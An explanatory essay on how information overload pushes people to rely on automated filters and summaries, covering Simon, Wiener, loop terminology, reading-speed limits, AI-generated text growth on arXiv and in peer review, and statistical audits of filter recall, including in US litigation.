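# Dependence on automated systems to handle information overload, and the loss of human control

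## What is the argument, and what does it mean to be in the loop?

Information overload occurs when more relevant material arrives than the people responsible for it have time to read. Intelligence analysts, doctors, lawyers and editors face it, and many now hand part of the reading to software. Search engines and news feeds pick out items. Large language models are AI systems that learn from text and can summarise, answer questions and write. They produce briefings that people read instead of the items. AI agents carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. "Automated actor" is a general name for software that selects, describes or acts on information without a person performing each step.

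Several writers have argued that people who depend on software to know what is going on may keep the authority to decide but lose the ability to use it. The six steps below reconstruct the argument from writers who each held parts of it, and the wording is not theirs.

1. More data arrive than people can read.
2. People therefore rely on machines to filter the data.
3. They then rely on machines to narrate what the data contain.
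4. They can check the machines' account only by means of other machines.
5. Their formal control over decisions stops giving them effective control.
6. Human agency shrinks.

Filtering means choosing which items a person will see. A filter's performance can be measured by its recall, the share of all important items that it lets through, and its precision, the share of the items it lets through that are important. Suppose 1,000 messages reach an office overnight and 20 of them matter. The filter passes 50, of which 15 matter, so its precision is 30 per cent and its recall is 75 per cent. Someone who reads only those 50 can work out the precision, but working out the recall also requires checking the other 950, which is the work the filter was meant to save.

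Narration means turning many items into one account, such as a summary, a briefing or an answer, that a person reads instead of the items themselves. It takes more away from the reader than filtering does, because a filtered inbox still holds original messages, while a summary holds only sentences about them.

Step 4 follows from this, up to a point. To check a summary against its sources, someone has to read the sources. A person can do that for a short file, but for a million documents it is the impossible task described in step 1, so the reader runs a search or asks a second model to check the first. The word "only" is a little too strong, since a person can still read fifty documents chosen at random. That works for common errors, but if just 20 of the million documents matter, the sample has about a one in a thousand chance of including any of them.

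In step 6, human agency means people's ability, individually or together, to understand their situation, choose for their own reasons and change the outcome.

### Scarce attention and slow hands

The first three steps owe most to Herbert Simon, a professor of computer science and psychology who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, began with his neighbours' pet rabbits. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information likewise consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information is poor in attention and has to ration it. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. In one extract that Conversable Economist (2015) reprinted, Simon tells his friends to include their reading time when they work out what the *New York Times* costs them.

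His best example came from a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches when a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the foreign minister, could get through everything the printers would deliver. The bottleneck moved from printing the dispatches to reading them. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes the passage to illustrate a design principle that people overlook.

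Simon proposed a machine he called an information condenser, which takes in more information than it puts out. He thought its designers should first ask how much information it could keep away from the rest of the organisation. *Information and Attention*, a later commentary on the lecture, reproduces his account of the two ways to do this. The system can receive and store material that others would otherwise have to receive, or it can "transform or filter" its input into something that takes fewer hours to read. These are almost exactly steps 2 and 3 of the argument, though Simon offered them as a remedy.

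He was not much worried about the side effects. He said people had always had ways of coping with more talk than they could answer, and recalled his father's rule about never signing anything in the presence of a salesman. Caulfield thinks him far too trusting of technology and prefers the two discussants who replied to him. The political scientist Karl Deutsch argued that organisations need some redundancy in how they handle information, so that a single bottleneck cannot eliminate something relevant. This applies to step 4, because a second machine is a useful check only if it does not share the blind spots of the first. The economist Martin Shubik warned against the opposite mistake of giving people all the information. He said full accounts with footnotes do not protect an ordinary stockholder and are an easy way to swindle one. So access to the originals does not by itself enable anyone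 to check a summary of them.

An older source for step 5 is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener (1960) argued that human slowness could nullify "our effective control of our machines", just as a driver who sees a wall and brakes may already have hit it. He was answering people who thought that a machine could never get out of hand because its makers could always interfere with it. He conceded that people might, in principle, come to understand anything a machine did, but the machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it, and criticism is useless by then.

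Wiener had modest machines in mind, such as checkers programs that could beat the person who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, using tactics nobody had foreseen. Even a slow machine can cause trouble. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output until unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is slow by a computer's standards, but the owner finds out about the problem even more slowly.

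Wiener wrote about speed and Simon about volume. The two problems have much the same effect on a person at a desk, because someone who takes a week to read a file gets the warning in it a week late.

### The cascade

Simon treated the abundance of information as a fact about the modern world. Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar at Monash University in Australia, has tried to explain how automation keeps adding to it. *Automated Media* (Andrejevic, 2020) describes a "cascading logic of automation" in which automated data collection leads to automated processing, which leads to automated response. Phones, cameras and sensors record all the time, without anyone deciding what is worth recording, and they soon produce so much data that only software can sort it. Once software makes sense of the data, the next logical step is to let software act on it too, because waiting for a human decision would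 slow the process.

Surveillance is Andrejevic's clearest case. Older forms deterred people, who behaved because someone might be watching. *Automating Surveillance* describes a newer form that exists alongside the old one and works whether or not the target knows about it. The promise is that comprehensive data collection will make prediction possible, so that the authorities can intervene first. He had already connected information overload with control in an earlier book, *Infoglut*, which examined data mining and similar techniques. Their promise is that whoever holds the data can use it without being an expert, or even understanding it.

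Taken to its limit, the cascade leads towards a system that captures all information about everything, all the time. Andrejevic calls this ambition "framelessness" and holds that it is an impossible fantasy, because any record of the world leaves something out. In a review of *Automated Media*, the media researcher Jakob Svensson (2020) explains that a system that had to settle every eventuality in advance would need infinite data or have to exclude some data that might be relevant.

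People can still build systems in pursuit of an impossible aim. When a system makes a bad prediction, its owners tend to conclude that it needs more data, so they collect more instead of questioning the aim. Andrejevic (2020), in *A Response to Jill Walker Rettberg*, gives the example of marketing software that claims to detect emotions from people's faces. Even if the software is quite wrong about what people feel, the company still shows them the advertisement. It has no reason to care about the error as long as the expression that the software labels as an emotion correlates with a greater chance of a sale.

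If he is right, step 2 partly causes step 1. A good filter makes it worthwhile to collect material that nobody could otherwise have used, and the amount collected grows to match. Buying a better filter would then be a poor way to escape overload, even if it looks sensible to each buyer.

Andrejevic's account only partly matches the six steps. His cascade ends in automated response, with nobody deciding, whereas the six steps end with a person who still signs. He also expected automated responses to displace narrative accounts, a tendency he calls "operationalism", in which acting matters more than understanding. *Automated Media* appeared before large language models were widely used. Software now produces many narrative accounts, so step 3 draws little on Andrejevic and more on Simon's condenser.

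Svensson found much of Andrejevic's book illuminating but the cascade hard to believe. He could not always tell whether Andrejevic was warning about a possible future or describing the present, and if it was the present, he wanted more evidence. He called the cascade metaphor "somewhat deterministic" and argued that automated collection and processing need not lead to automated decisions. The reasoning reminded him of school campaigns in which one puff of marijuana leads to heroin. In his own study of newsroom automation, and in other newsroom research he cites, people kept negotiating and deliberating as they automated tasks that journalists used to do. He acknowledged that journalism may not be representative of other trades.

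The newsroom evidence is limited because it concerns how people adopt automation. An editorial team can deliberate at length over a filter and still have no way to tell afterwards what it drops. But Svensson's logical point holds, and it applies to the six steps as much as to the cascade. People can stop after any step, so each one needs its own evidence.

Andrejevic has replied in detail to a different criticism, from Jill Walker Rettberg, who reviewed the book for the journal *Convergence*. She faulted him for failing to see that total knowledge is a fantasy. The journal's editors told him that their policy didn't allow them to publish a response, so he posted one on a blog in February 2020. He protested that the book's own argument was, almost word for word, that total knowledge is a fantasy. He also complained that she had merged two meanings of "bias": unfair treatment of particular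 groups, and the way any choice of technology favors some ways of doing things over others.

The passages he quotes support what he says about the fantasy, but they do not answer Svensson's objection that collection need not lead to automated decisions. His closest answer is a line from the book in which he says he is describing "tendencies and trajectories". On that reading, the cascade is a pressure that people can resist, and the reply contains no evidence of how strong it is.

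### Three positions for a person

Svensson's journalists were still making decisions, whereas nobody is at the end of Andrejevic's cascade. The usual terms for the range between these two cases come from the debate on armed drones and other robotic weapons. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves or commands the action. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or override it. People are *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gave an early statement of the three categories and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

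In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher took the distinction from that debate, by way of the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, and applied it to public administration. His example is a tax authority. With a human in the loop, algorithms select taxpayers for audit only when an official asks them to. With a human on the loop, the system continually searches the data for patterns and issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses unprompted, and officials decide whether to carry them out. With humans out of the loop, the authority leaves everything to the machines.

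In Danaher's example, an official's position relative to the loop depends on which action one counts. The official in the loop gives an order at the start but need not look at any particular taxpayer the software picks. The officials on the loop have to act before anyone is arrested, so they are in the loop for the arrest, and only the warrant is issued without them. A taxpayer therefore learns very little from the claim that "a human is in the loop" without knowing which action has to wait for the human.

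Governments and campaigners also classify these weapons differently. The US Defense Department's directive of November 2012 distinguishes "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets or types of target that an operator has selected, from "human-supervised autonomous" weapons, which correspond to a human on the loop. Its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers both supervised weapons and those with nobody on the loop, so two people could agree to restrict "autonomous" weapons and have different weapons in mind. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) compares the directive's terms with the "loop" terms.

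Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "out of the loop" in yet another sense, to describe an operator who has lost track of what the system is doing. The operator may still be at the controls, with every switch in reach.

### Formal and effective control

That operator still has formal control, which is the recognised authority to approve, change or stop a decision. But the operator has lost effective control, which also requires the information, time, skill and practical power to use that authority.

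Wiener illustrated the difference with two medical conditions. Paralysis stops a patient from moving at all. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have working muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener thought that people in charge of a fast machine could end up like the second patient. Being able to change the machine's course does not help them if they lack the information that would lead them to consider it.

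The loop terms describe when a system may act, but they don't cover whether the person is in any condition to object. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that they were "effectively out-of-the-loop". It also questioned the supervision of existing systems, including the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, reported that the operator has half a second to use a veto, and that few operators are willing to challenge the machine because they believe its judgement is better than theirs. This reluctance is a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag, and it would remain even if the operator had a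 full minute to decide.

More time alone would not help an official who cannot understand the recommendation. Danaher distinguishes systems that someone can explain in ordinary language from systems that rely on factors too complex for people to follow. He writes that people in or on the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess systems of the latter kind. A tax official could spend all afternoon on a case selected by such a system and still not know whether it had picked the right taxpayer.

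Having too much to oversee can have the same effect. The Pentagon's directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Human Rights Watch found the wording too unclear to tell whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would satisfy it. The same problem arises in offices. An official who must approve 400 audits in an eight-hour day is in the loop for all of them but has only 72 seconds for each. A colleague on the loop who gets three alerts a day, each with the complete file, probably has more effective control, although the formal description of the job suggests less. A clerk with enough time and the right to overrule the software may still have little practical power to do so if a manager counts every overruling as a mistake.

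A person can lose effective control of one decision without losing agency. People hand decisions to others all the time, often gladly, and a good filter would give Simon's foreign minister hours to spend on something else. People also depended on capable subordinates long before computers existed. Wiener remarked that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated the actions of his less intelligent Roman master, because the master wanted both intelligence and subservience, and the two do not go together.

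Step 6 is therefore the claim that, across many decisions, people lose more in understanding and choice than they gain in time. It matters which people are counted, because the minister might gain overall while the citizens whose cases the filter sorted do not. Danaher is concerned with the legitimacy of public decisions, and so with the people who have to live under them.

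## Does too much data force people to rely on machines?

How much a person can take in depends partly on reading speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. Textbooks had long given 300 as the normal speed, a figure from experiments that used easy passages and in some cases lasted less than two minutes.

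Practice cannot raise reading speed very far. Brysbaert reproduces a rough estimate that the eye takes in about seven letters each time it stops and stops about four times a second, which works out to 280 words a minute. He also cites a review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) proposes a more general limit. It estimates that almost every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather roughly a billion bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The paper's main example is a skilled typist who produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. People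 who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in information at a similar rate. One record holder absorbed the 65 bits needed to know the cube's arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or nearly 12 bits a second.

The figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table gives about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure also depends on what counts as a different action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A typist's choice of key counts towards the rate, but pressing the same key harder does not, because it leaves the text unchanged. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious control of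 movement, though he accepted the figure for conscious tasks.

None of this measures how important the information is, or how good a person's judgement is. Picking one report out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits, which a person can process in little more than a second, but only if they already know which one to pick. For anyone with a full inbox, it is more useful to know that people do this kind of work one thing at a time. Listeners follow one conversation in a crowded room, and even chess grandmasters consider their possible moves one after another, so a second screen would not double what a reader takes in. Zheng and Meister suggest helping blind people with a computer that describes the objects and people around them in words, instead of feeding raw camera images into the eye. Their suggestion supports letting a machine select and describe information even when one person is looking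 at one room.

### An office with 10,000 reports a day

Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports a day, and each takes three minutes to read, which makes it about 714 words long at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute. Someone who reads for six hours a day gets through 120 reports, so reading them all would take 84 people. If the office has only ten, 8,800 reports go unread each day. The education website Education Progress puts the fastest reading with comprehension, under laboratory conditions, at no more than 800 words a minute, and even at that speed the office would need 25 readers.

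The office could hire the other 74 people, but it would have to pay their salaries, and its head would still have too much to read. If her staff pass on only one report in twenty, 500 reach her desk, and they take 25 hours to read. She can appoint deputies to cut the 500 down, but then she depends on what they select. Hiring works best where the volume is steady and whoever reads an item can settle it, as with exam scripts.

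Collecting less is cheaper. If the office closed enough of its sources to bring the intake down to 1,200, ten readers could cover everything. The office would lose whatever those sources would have reported, and it may never find out what it missed. The choice is easy if some sources have produced nothing useful for years. But a hospital laboratory can't withhold blood results just because the doctors are busy.

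A random sample of 1,200 reports works very well for estimating how common a complaint is. If a fifth of the day's reports mention a faulty part, the sample will usually put the share within about two percentage points of the truth. But any given report has an 88 per cent chance of going unread, so an office looking for a single warning should not rely on a sample.

The unread reports could also wait, which works for a surge. If 10,000 reports came in once a fortnight, ten readers would clear them on the ninth working day. When 10,000 come in every day, the backlog grows by 8,800 a day. After ten days, a new report has 88,000 others ahead of it and waits about 73 working days for a reader. After a year of 250 working days, the backlog reaches 2.2 million, and ten readers would need more than seven years to clear it even if nothing new arrived.

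People often skim instead. Ten readers have 60 hours a day between them, or 21.6 seconds for each report, enough for about 85 words. If they spent half their time skimming, they could look at the first 43 words of every report and still read 600 in full. They would miss any report whose important point comes further down, but an office could make this happen less by requiring senders to put the main point in the first sentence.

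Other people can do some of the selecting. Senders can mark their reports as urgent, or the office can read another organisation's digest. This saves the office time, but somebody else has to do the work, and the office takes on that person's idea of what matters. Senders also have a reason to exaggerate. If one report in ten is marked urgent, the office can read every marked report, but once senders learn that it ignores the rest, they will probably mark everything.

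Finally, software can scan all 10,000 reports and pass on the 1,200 it ranks highest. If 100 of the day's reports matter, a random 1,200 would contain 12 of them on average, so a filter beats random selection if it finds more than 12. A decent keyword search might manage that. Beating a person who skims the reports is harder, and the office has to pay people to read some of the reports the software rejected to know whether it does.

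A machine is the better choice when more reports consistently arrive each day than people can skim, and the important ones are rare, urgent and similar to ones people have recognised before. If the office can turn senders away, or only wants to know about averages, it has easier options. With 10,000 reports a day, the ten readers can't read everything, but they can still choose what to read themselves. At 100,000, they would have about two seconds per report, enough for nine words, which is too little for skimming. Reading every report in full would take 834 people. Whether the office needs a machine therefore depends largely on how fast the intake grows.

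### Cheap writing and expensive reading

Large language models have made text much easier to produce. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of their effect on the web. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web, and ran software that detects AI-generated text. Such software sometimes flags human writing and misses AI writing, so they corrected for both errors, partly by checking how often it flagged pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

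The increase is uneven. The share was 27.5 per cent of pages on the websites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. It was 11.6 per cent on the most central sites and about 6 per cent on American government and university domains. Someone who mostly reads well-known sites will therefore see less of it than the overall figure suggests.

However, the 24 per cent is a share of pages, and it can rise without giving anyone more to read. It includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised, and it also rises when a shop replaces its old product descriptions with AI text. Visokay and colleagues also cite an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. The two findings are compatible, because the share among all existing pages can keep rising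 while the share among new ones stays flat, but neither shows that people have more to read.

The clearest case of growing volume is arXiv, the online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, analysed its monthly submission counts in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* Submissions had grown by about 9 per cent a year for three decades, and they reached a record 40,363 in September 2026. Mathematics papers with no computer science listing more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

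Contaldi looked for the dates when growth changed, without using AI detectors. He found a break between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. The increase was largest in fields where people can do the research at a desk. In mathematics, single-author papers rose by 70 per cent between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. About two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from a larger number of authors, rather than from a few people submitting many papers.

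This evidence is circumstantial. Submission counts don't show which papers a model helped to write, or whether the papers are any good, and Contaldi accepts that an unrelated change in the formal sciences could have produced the same pattern. His own paper is an example of what he describes. An AI agent working under his direction collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours. He thinks this would otherwise have taken him at least a working week.

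Suppose an office report takes an hour to write by hand and three minutes to read. One reader can then keep up with 20 writers. If a writer instead uses a model to send one report a minute, keeping up with that writer takes three readers. The hour of writing also discouraged people from sending reports they thought were worthless. Without it, readers get more reports and lose one of the signs that a report was worth sending.

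Growing numbers of submissions have already led academic conferences to this kind of reliance. According to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026), submissions to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 12,107 in 2025 to 24,371 in 2026. Peer review relies on unpaid researchers, many of whom are writing more papers themselves. At ICLR, another large conference, one analysis estimated that 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews submitted for 2026 were written entirely by AI. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) warns of a loop in which AI-written reviews determine whether AI-written submissions are accepted.

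Some organisers have adopted machine reading openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the AI association AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference one clearly labelled AI review, in addition to the human reviews. It is harder to tell why ICLR reviewers used AI, because an estimate of how many reviews came from AI does not show whether the reviewers had too much to read or just wanted to save time. Software maintainers face a similar imbalance with code that AI agents submit.

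arXiv has tried to take in less. 404 Media reported that its computer science section would restrict review articles and position papers after an onslaught of AI-generated ones. In 2026 it added a year's suspension for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", as its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026), such as references to papers that do not exist. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. Somebody has to check the references to find the fake ones, which is more reading.

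On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Contaldi found no visible reduction in the first three weeks, and by 23 October the month's count was already 14 per cent above the total for all of October 2025. His analysis suggests this is because the limit could have affected only a minority of mathematics papers. In September no more than 23.5 per cent of them had an author with three or more papers that month. Three weeks is a short trial. A tighter limit would do more, but it would also turn away people with honest work to share.

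The rule about review articles also affects researchers who can't keep up with a field and rely on a survey by someone who has. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) describes a sharp rise in the number of survey papers on arXiv since 2022 and signs that models wrote some of them. The title compares them to an attack that disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. A researcher who used to read one survey instead of a hundred papers may now have to choose among a dozen surveys without knowing which of the authors have read the papers.

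Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that overload affects whole societies, with individuals, institutions and governments facing more complexity than they can handle and making worse decisions as a result. He describes a loop in which overloaded institutions fail to govern AI well, and badly governed AI then adds to their load. Instead of relying on a machine, overloaded regulators may leave matters to the market, which amounts to deregulation.

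Lahlou offers an argument but no measurements of his own. He also uses "cognitive overload" to cover disinformation, job losses and a declining sense of meaning, though a worker who loses a job and an official with 400 unread files need different kinds of help. A narrower measure, such as the share of documents that officials are required to read but don't, would make the idea easier to test.

### Overload is old

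The historian Ann Blair showed in *Too Much to Know* (2010) that scholars complained about having too much to read long before computers, and before printing. Seneca thought in the first century that an abundance of books was a distraction. In the thirteenth century, the friar Vincent of Beauvais compiled an enormous encyclopaedia of extracts because there were too many books and too little time. Conrad Gessner complained about the harmful abundance of books in 1545, in a catalogue that tried to list every known work in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. People responded by making alphabetical indexes, collections of excerpts and bibliographies, and scholarship continued.

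Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, made the same point in a 2008 talk, arguing that the problem is not information overload but "filter failure". Publishers used to pay for printing before they knew whether a book would sell, so they had a reason to refuse bad ones. The internet removed that cost, and the filter with it. For centuries there has been more to read than anyone could manage, so Shirky advised people who feel overwhelmed to ask which filter has stopped working and design another.

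On this view, the office's 84 readers are beside the point, because unread material matters only if somebody has a duty to know what is in it. Nobody expects a librarian to have read the whole library, and most people with a full inbox have no duty to know what most of the messages say. That is a good reason to reject the idea that unread material is an emergency in itself. It also makes step 2 seem less alarming, because readers have always depended on somebody else's selection.

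Most of those selectors were people, though, so the history is much better evidence that people depend on filters than that they depend on machines. The selectors also had more time. Gessner's catalogue appeared about ninety years after Gutenberg's Bible. arXiv used to grow by 9 per cent a year, doubling in about eight years, but its mathematics submissions have now doubled in one. By Shirky's own reasoning, the effort of writing was a filter, and language models have weakened it much as the internet weakened the filter imposed by the cost of printing. People may well design a good replacement, but past success doesn't guarantee that they will do so in time, or that a person will be able to operate it without a machine.

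### Who decided to collect it?

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman raises a different objection in her work on the American military, including *Imaginaries of Omniscience* (2023). Defence officials commonly argue that they need automation because their sensors gather far more data than analysts can examine. Suchman replies that this argument takes mass collection for granted, even though people decided to fly the drones and keep the recordings. If officials treat the volume of data as a given, automation looks inevitable, and nobody has to ask whether they should have gathered so much.

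She also doubts that the data contains a clear signal that faster processing would reveal. What people on the ground are doing may be ambiguous, and a system that treats the ambiguity as noise can produce a confident answer without anyone understanding the situation better. An office that accepted her argument would review what it collects before buying any software, asking who needs each source and what decisions its reports have changed. Andrejevic's cascade adds a practical reason to do this early, since a better filter makes it worthwhile to collect even more.

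Blair's history gives Suchman some support. Printing contributed to Renaissance scholars' overload, but they also created some of it themselves by stockpiling notes and excerpts on a huge scale, partly because they feared that learning would be lost again, as much ancient learning had been.

Suchman's objection is weaker where organisations receive material they didn't ask for. An emergency call centre can't reduce the number of emergencies, and arXiv didn't ask for the extra 4,258 mathematics papers. These organisations do set some limits, such as how long a submission may be or how many one person can send, but strict limits also keep out real emergencies and good papers. An intelligence agency that records a city around the clock has much more freedom to stop, so if it says that the volume of data forces it to use machines, that volume is the result of its own decision to keep recording.

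## What do people lose when a machine chooses what they read?

Suppose the office with 10,000 reports a day and ten readers installs a filter. The software scores each report by estimating how likely a reader is to find it important, based on its wording, its sender and its resemblance to reports that readers previously marked as important. It ranks the reports by score, and the office sets the cut-off at the top 1,200, which is all its staff can read. The readers see only those. They mark each one as important or not, and the software uses the marks to adjust how it scores the next day's reports.

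If 100 of the day's reports matter and the filter passes 90 of them, its recall is 90 per cent. Its precision is only 7.5 per cent, because it also passes 1,110 false alarms. The other ten important reports are among the 8,800 that nobody will open.

The readers know about the false alarms because they had to read them. If they complain, the office can raise the cut-off. Suppose the top 600 reports contain 80 of the 100 important ones. Precision rises to 13 per cent and readers save half a day, but recall falls to 80 per cent. Readers don't notice the missing reports and so can't complain about them, which means that complaints tend to make a filter stricter.

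### How a blind spot survives

Relying on readers' marks can also stop the filter from improving. Imagine that staff at one factory write "running warm" where everybody else writes "overheating". The filter learned from old reports that overheating matters, so it gives this factory's reports low scores, and they make up eight of the ten daily misses. Nobody reads these reports or marks them as important, so when the software next updates its scoring, it still has no example of an important report that contains "running warm". If its designers count every unread report as unimportant as a shortcut, the software gets eight more examples each day that wrongly label the phrase as harmless.

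The philosopher Kevin Macnish describes a similar trap in *Unblinking Eyes* (2012), a paper on the ethics of automating camera surveillance. He imagines a city with 5,000 shoplifters, including all 2,000 of its teenagers. The camera operators dislike teenagers and mostly film them, so a programmer working from their footage writes software that looks for teenage behaviour. If the software flags all the teenagers and nobody else, its precision is 100 per cent, because everyone it flags is a shoplifter. Its recall is 40 per cent, because it misses the 3,000 adult shoplifters, who never appear in the data its owners use to judge it.

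The office can protect itself by giving its readers a random sample of low-scoring reports and letting the software learn from the readers' marks on those too. The sample also lets the office estimate how much the filter misses.

### Auditing the rejects

Readers cannot get that estimate from the reports the filter passes alone. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no method can put a useful limit on a filter's misses using only people's judgements of what it let through. The 1,200 reports on the readers' desks would look the same whether the 8,800 rejects contained ten important reports or a thousand.

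The office draws 300 of the 8,800 rejected reports at random and has someone read them, which takes 15 hours. Suppose none of the 300 is important. If 1 per cent of all the rejects were important, a sample of that size would miss them all slightly less than one time in twenty, so the office can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is no more than about 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of 8,800 is 88 reports. If the filter caught 90 important reports and missed 88, its recall was about 51 per cent.

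The filter actually missed ten important reports, but a sample of 300 contains none of them about 71 per cent of the time. The office has probably done everything right, yet it still can't tell a filter that catches nine in ten important reports from one that catches half.

A more convincing result requires much more reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that to rule out *m* missed items among *N* rejects, an audit has to examine on the order of *N/m* rejects, even if the filter has missed nothing. For 95 per cent confidence, the sample has to be roughly three times *N/m*. Ruling out 88 misses takes about 300 reports. Ruling out ten takes about 2,300, or 115 hours of reading, and the ten readers have only 60 hours a day between them. The office would also have to find no missed items in those 2,300 reports, which is unlikely if the filter has missed ten.

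Checking recall takes a large sample because important reports are rare. If the filter had caught 900 important reports, the same sample of 300 with no important reports in it would have put recall at 91 per cent or higher, because the filter would have missed at most 88. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1 per cent of items are relevant, as in the office, so an audit that limits the misses to half a per cent of the whole collection guarantees a recall of only 50 per cent.

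The office can spread the work by auditing 300 rejects every day and adding up the results, as long as the filter and the kind of reports coming in don't change much. After eight days it will have read 2,400 rejects and probably found two or three important ones. Finding three would suggest about 11 misses a day and a recall of 89 per cent. Allowing for chance, recall could be as low as about 76 per cent, but that is a much more useful lower limit than 51 per cent.

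The office has to draw part of the sample from the whole ranking, not only from just below the cut-off. Most of the near misses are just below it, but the reports about machines "running warm" may be at the very bottom. If the office retrains the filter on the misses it found, it needs a fresh sample to measure the new version, because the filter has now been trained on answers from the old one.

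Many chatbots now also depend on a filter that picks a few passages from a large collection, and they write their answers from those passages. Someone who reads only the answer doesn't see the relevant passages the filter missed or the irrelevant ones it let through.

### Filters in court

American lawyers have argued about such audits for years. In a civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side requests, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Under technology-assisted review, lawyers classify some documents, and software learns from their decisions and ranks the rest. The opponent has good reason to ask what the software rejected, because the company using it may benefit if the software misses something.

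*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order of the federal court for northern Illinois in a price-fixing case against chicken producers, contains a protocol for estimating recall, the share of responsive documents that a review finds. After reviewing its documents, a party draws 500 that its reviewers marked responsive, 500 that they marked not responsive, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. An expert on the case classifies all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from or how it was classified earlier. The party then scales up the results to estimate recall for the whole collection.

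Suppose reviewers marked 10,000 documents as responsive and 40,000 as not responsive, and the software excluded another 450,000. The expert checks a sample from each group and agrees with 450 of 500 marked responsive, but finds 10 responsive documents among 500 that reviewers rejected and 4 among 2,000 that the software excluded. Scaling up these samples suggests that the review found about 9,000 responsive documents, the reviewers wrongly rejected 800, and the software missed 900. The review therefore found about 84 per cent of the responsive documents, a measure called recall. Each responsive document in the sample of exclusions represents 225 others, so a single disputed email can change the result noticeably.

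The order treats a recall of around 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with an adequate review, but not as a pass mark, because the quantity and nature of the missed documents also matter. This is sensible, since a company could find 95 per cent of the responsive emails and miss the one in which its managers agreed on a price.

Parties fight over these samples. In an article for employers' lawyers about the chicken order, Weiner and Backhouse (2019) quote a legal guide that calls the disclosure of such sets, including their irrelevant documents, one of the most contentious issues in the field. In *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020), from a federal court in Florida, the two sides could not agree how many relevant documents the sample of rejects contained. They settled by having the defendants search the unread material further, so the audit gave the plaintiffs enough leverage to get more of the documents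 read.

An audit can also miss relevant documents that were discarded before the software ran. The law firm Sidley summarises a chemicals case, *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, in which the defendants planned to cut down their documents with search terms before applying the software, and to measure only what the software missed. A court-appointed special master found this unreasonable because it ignored everything the search terms had removed. If search terms keep 70 per cent of the relevant documents and the software finds 80 per cent of those, the defendants can report a recall of 80 per cent when the true figure is 56 per cent.

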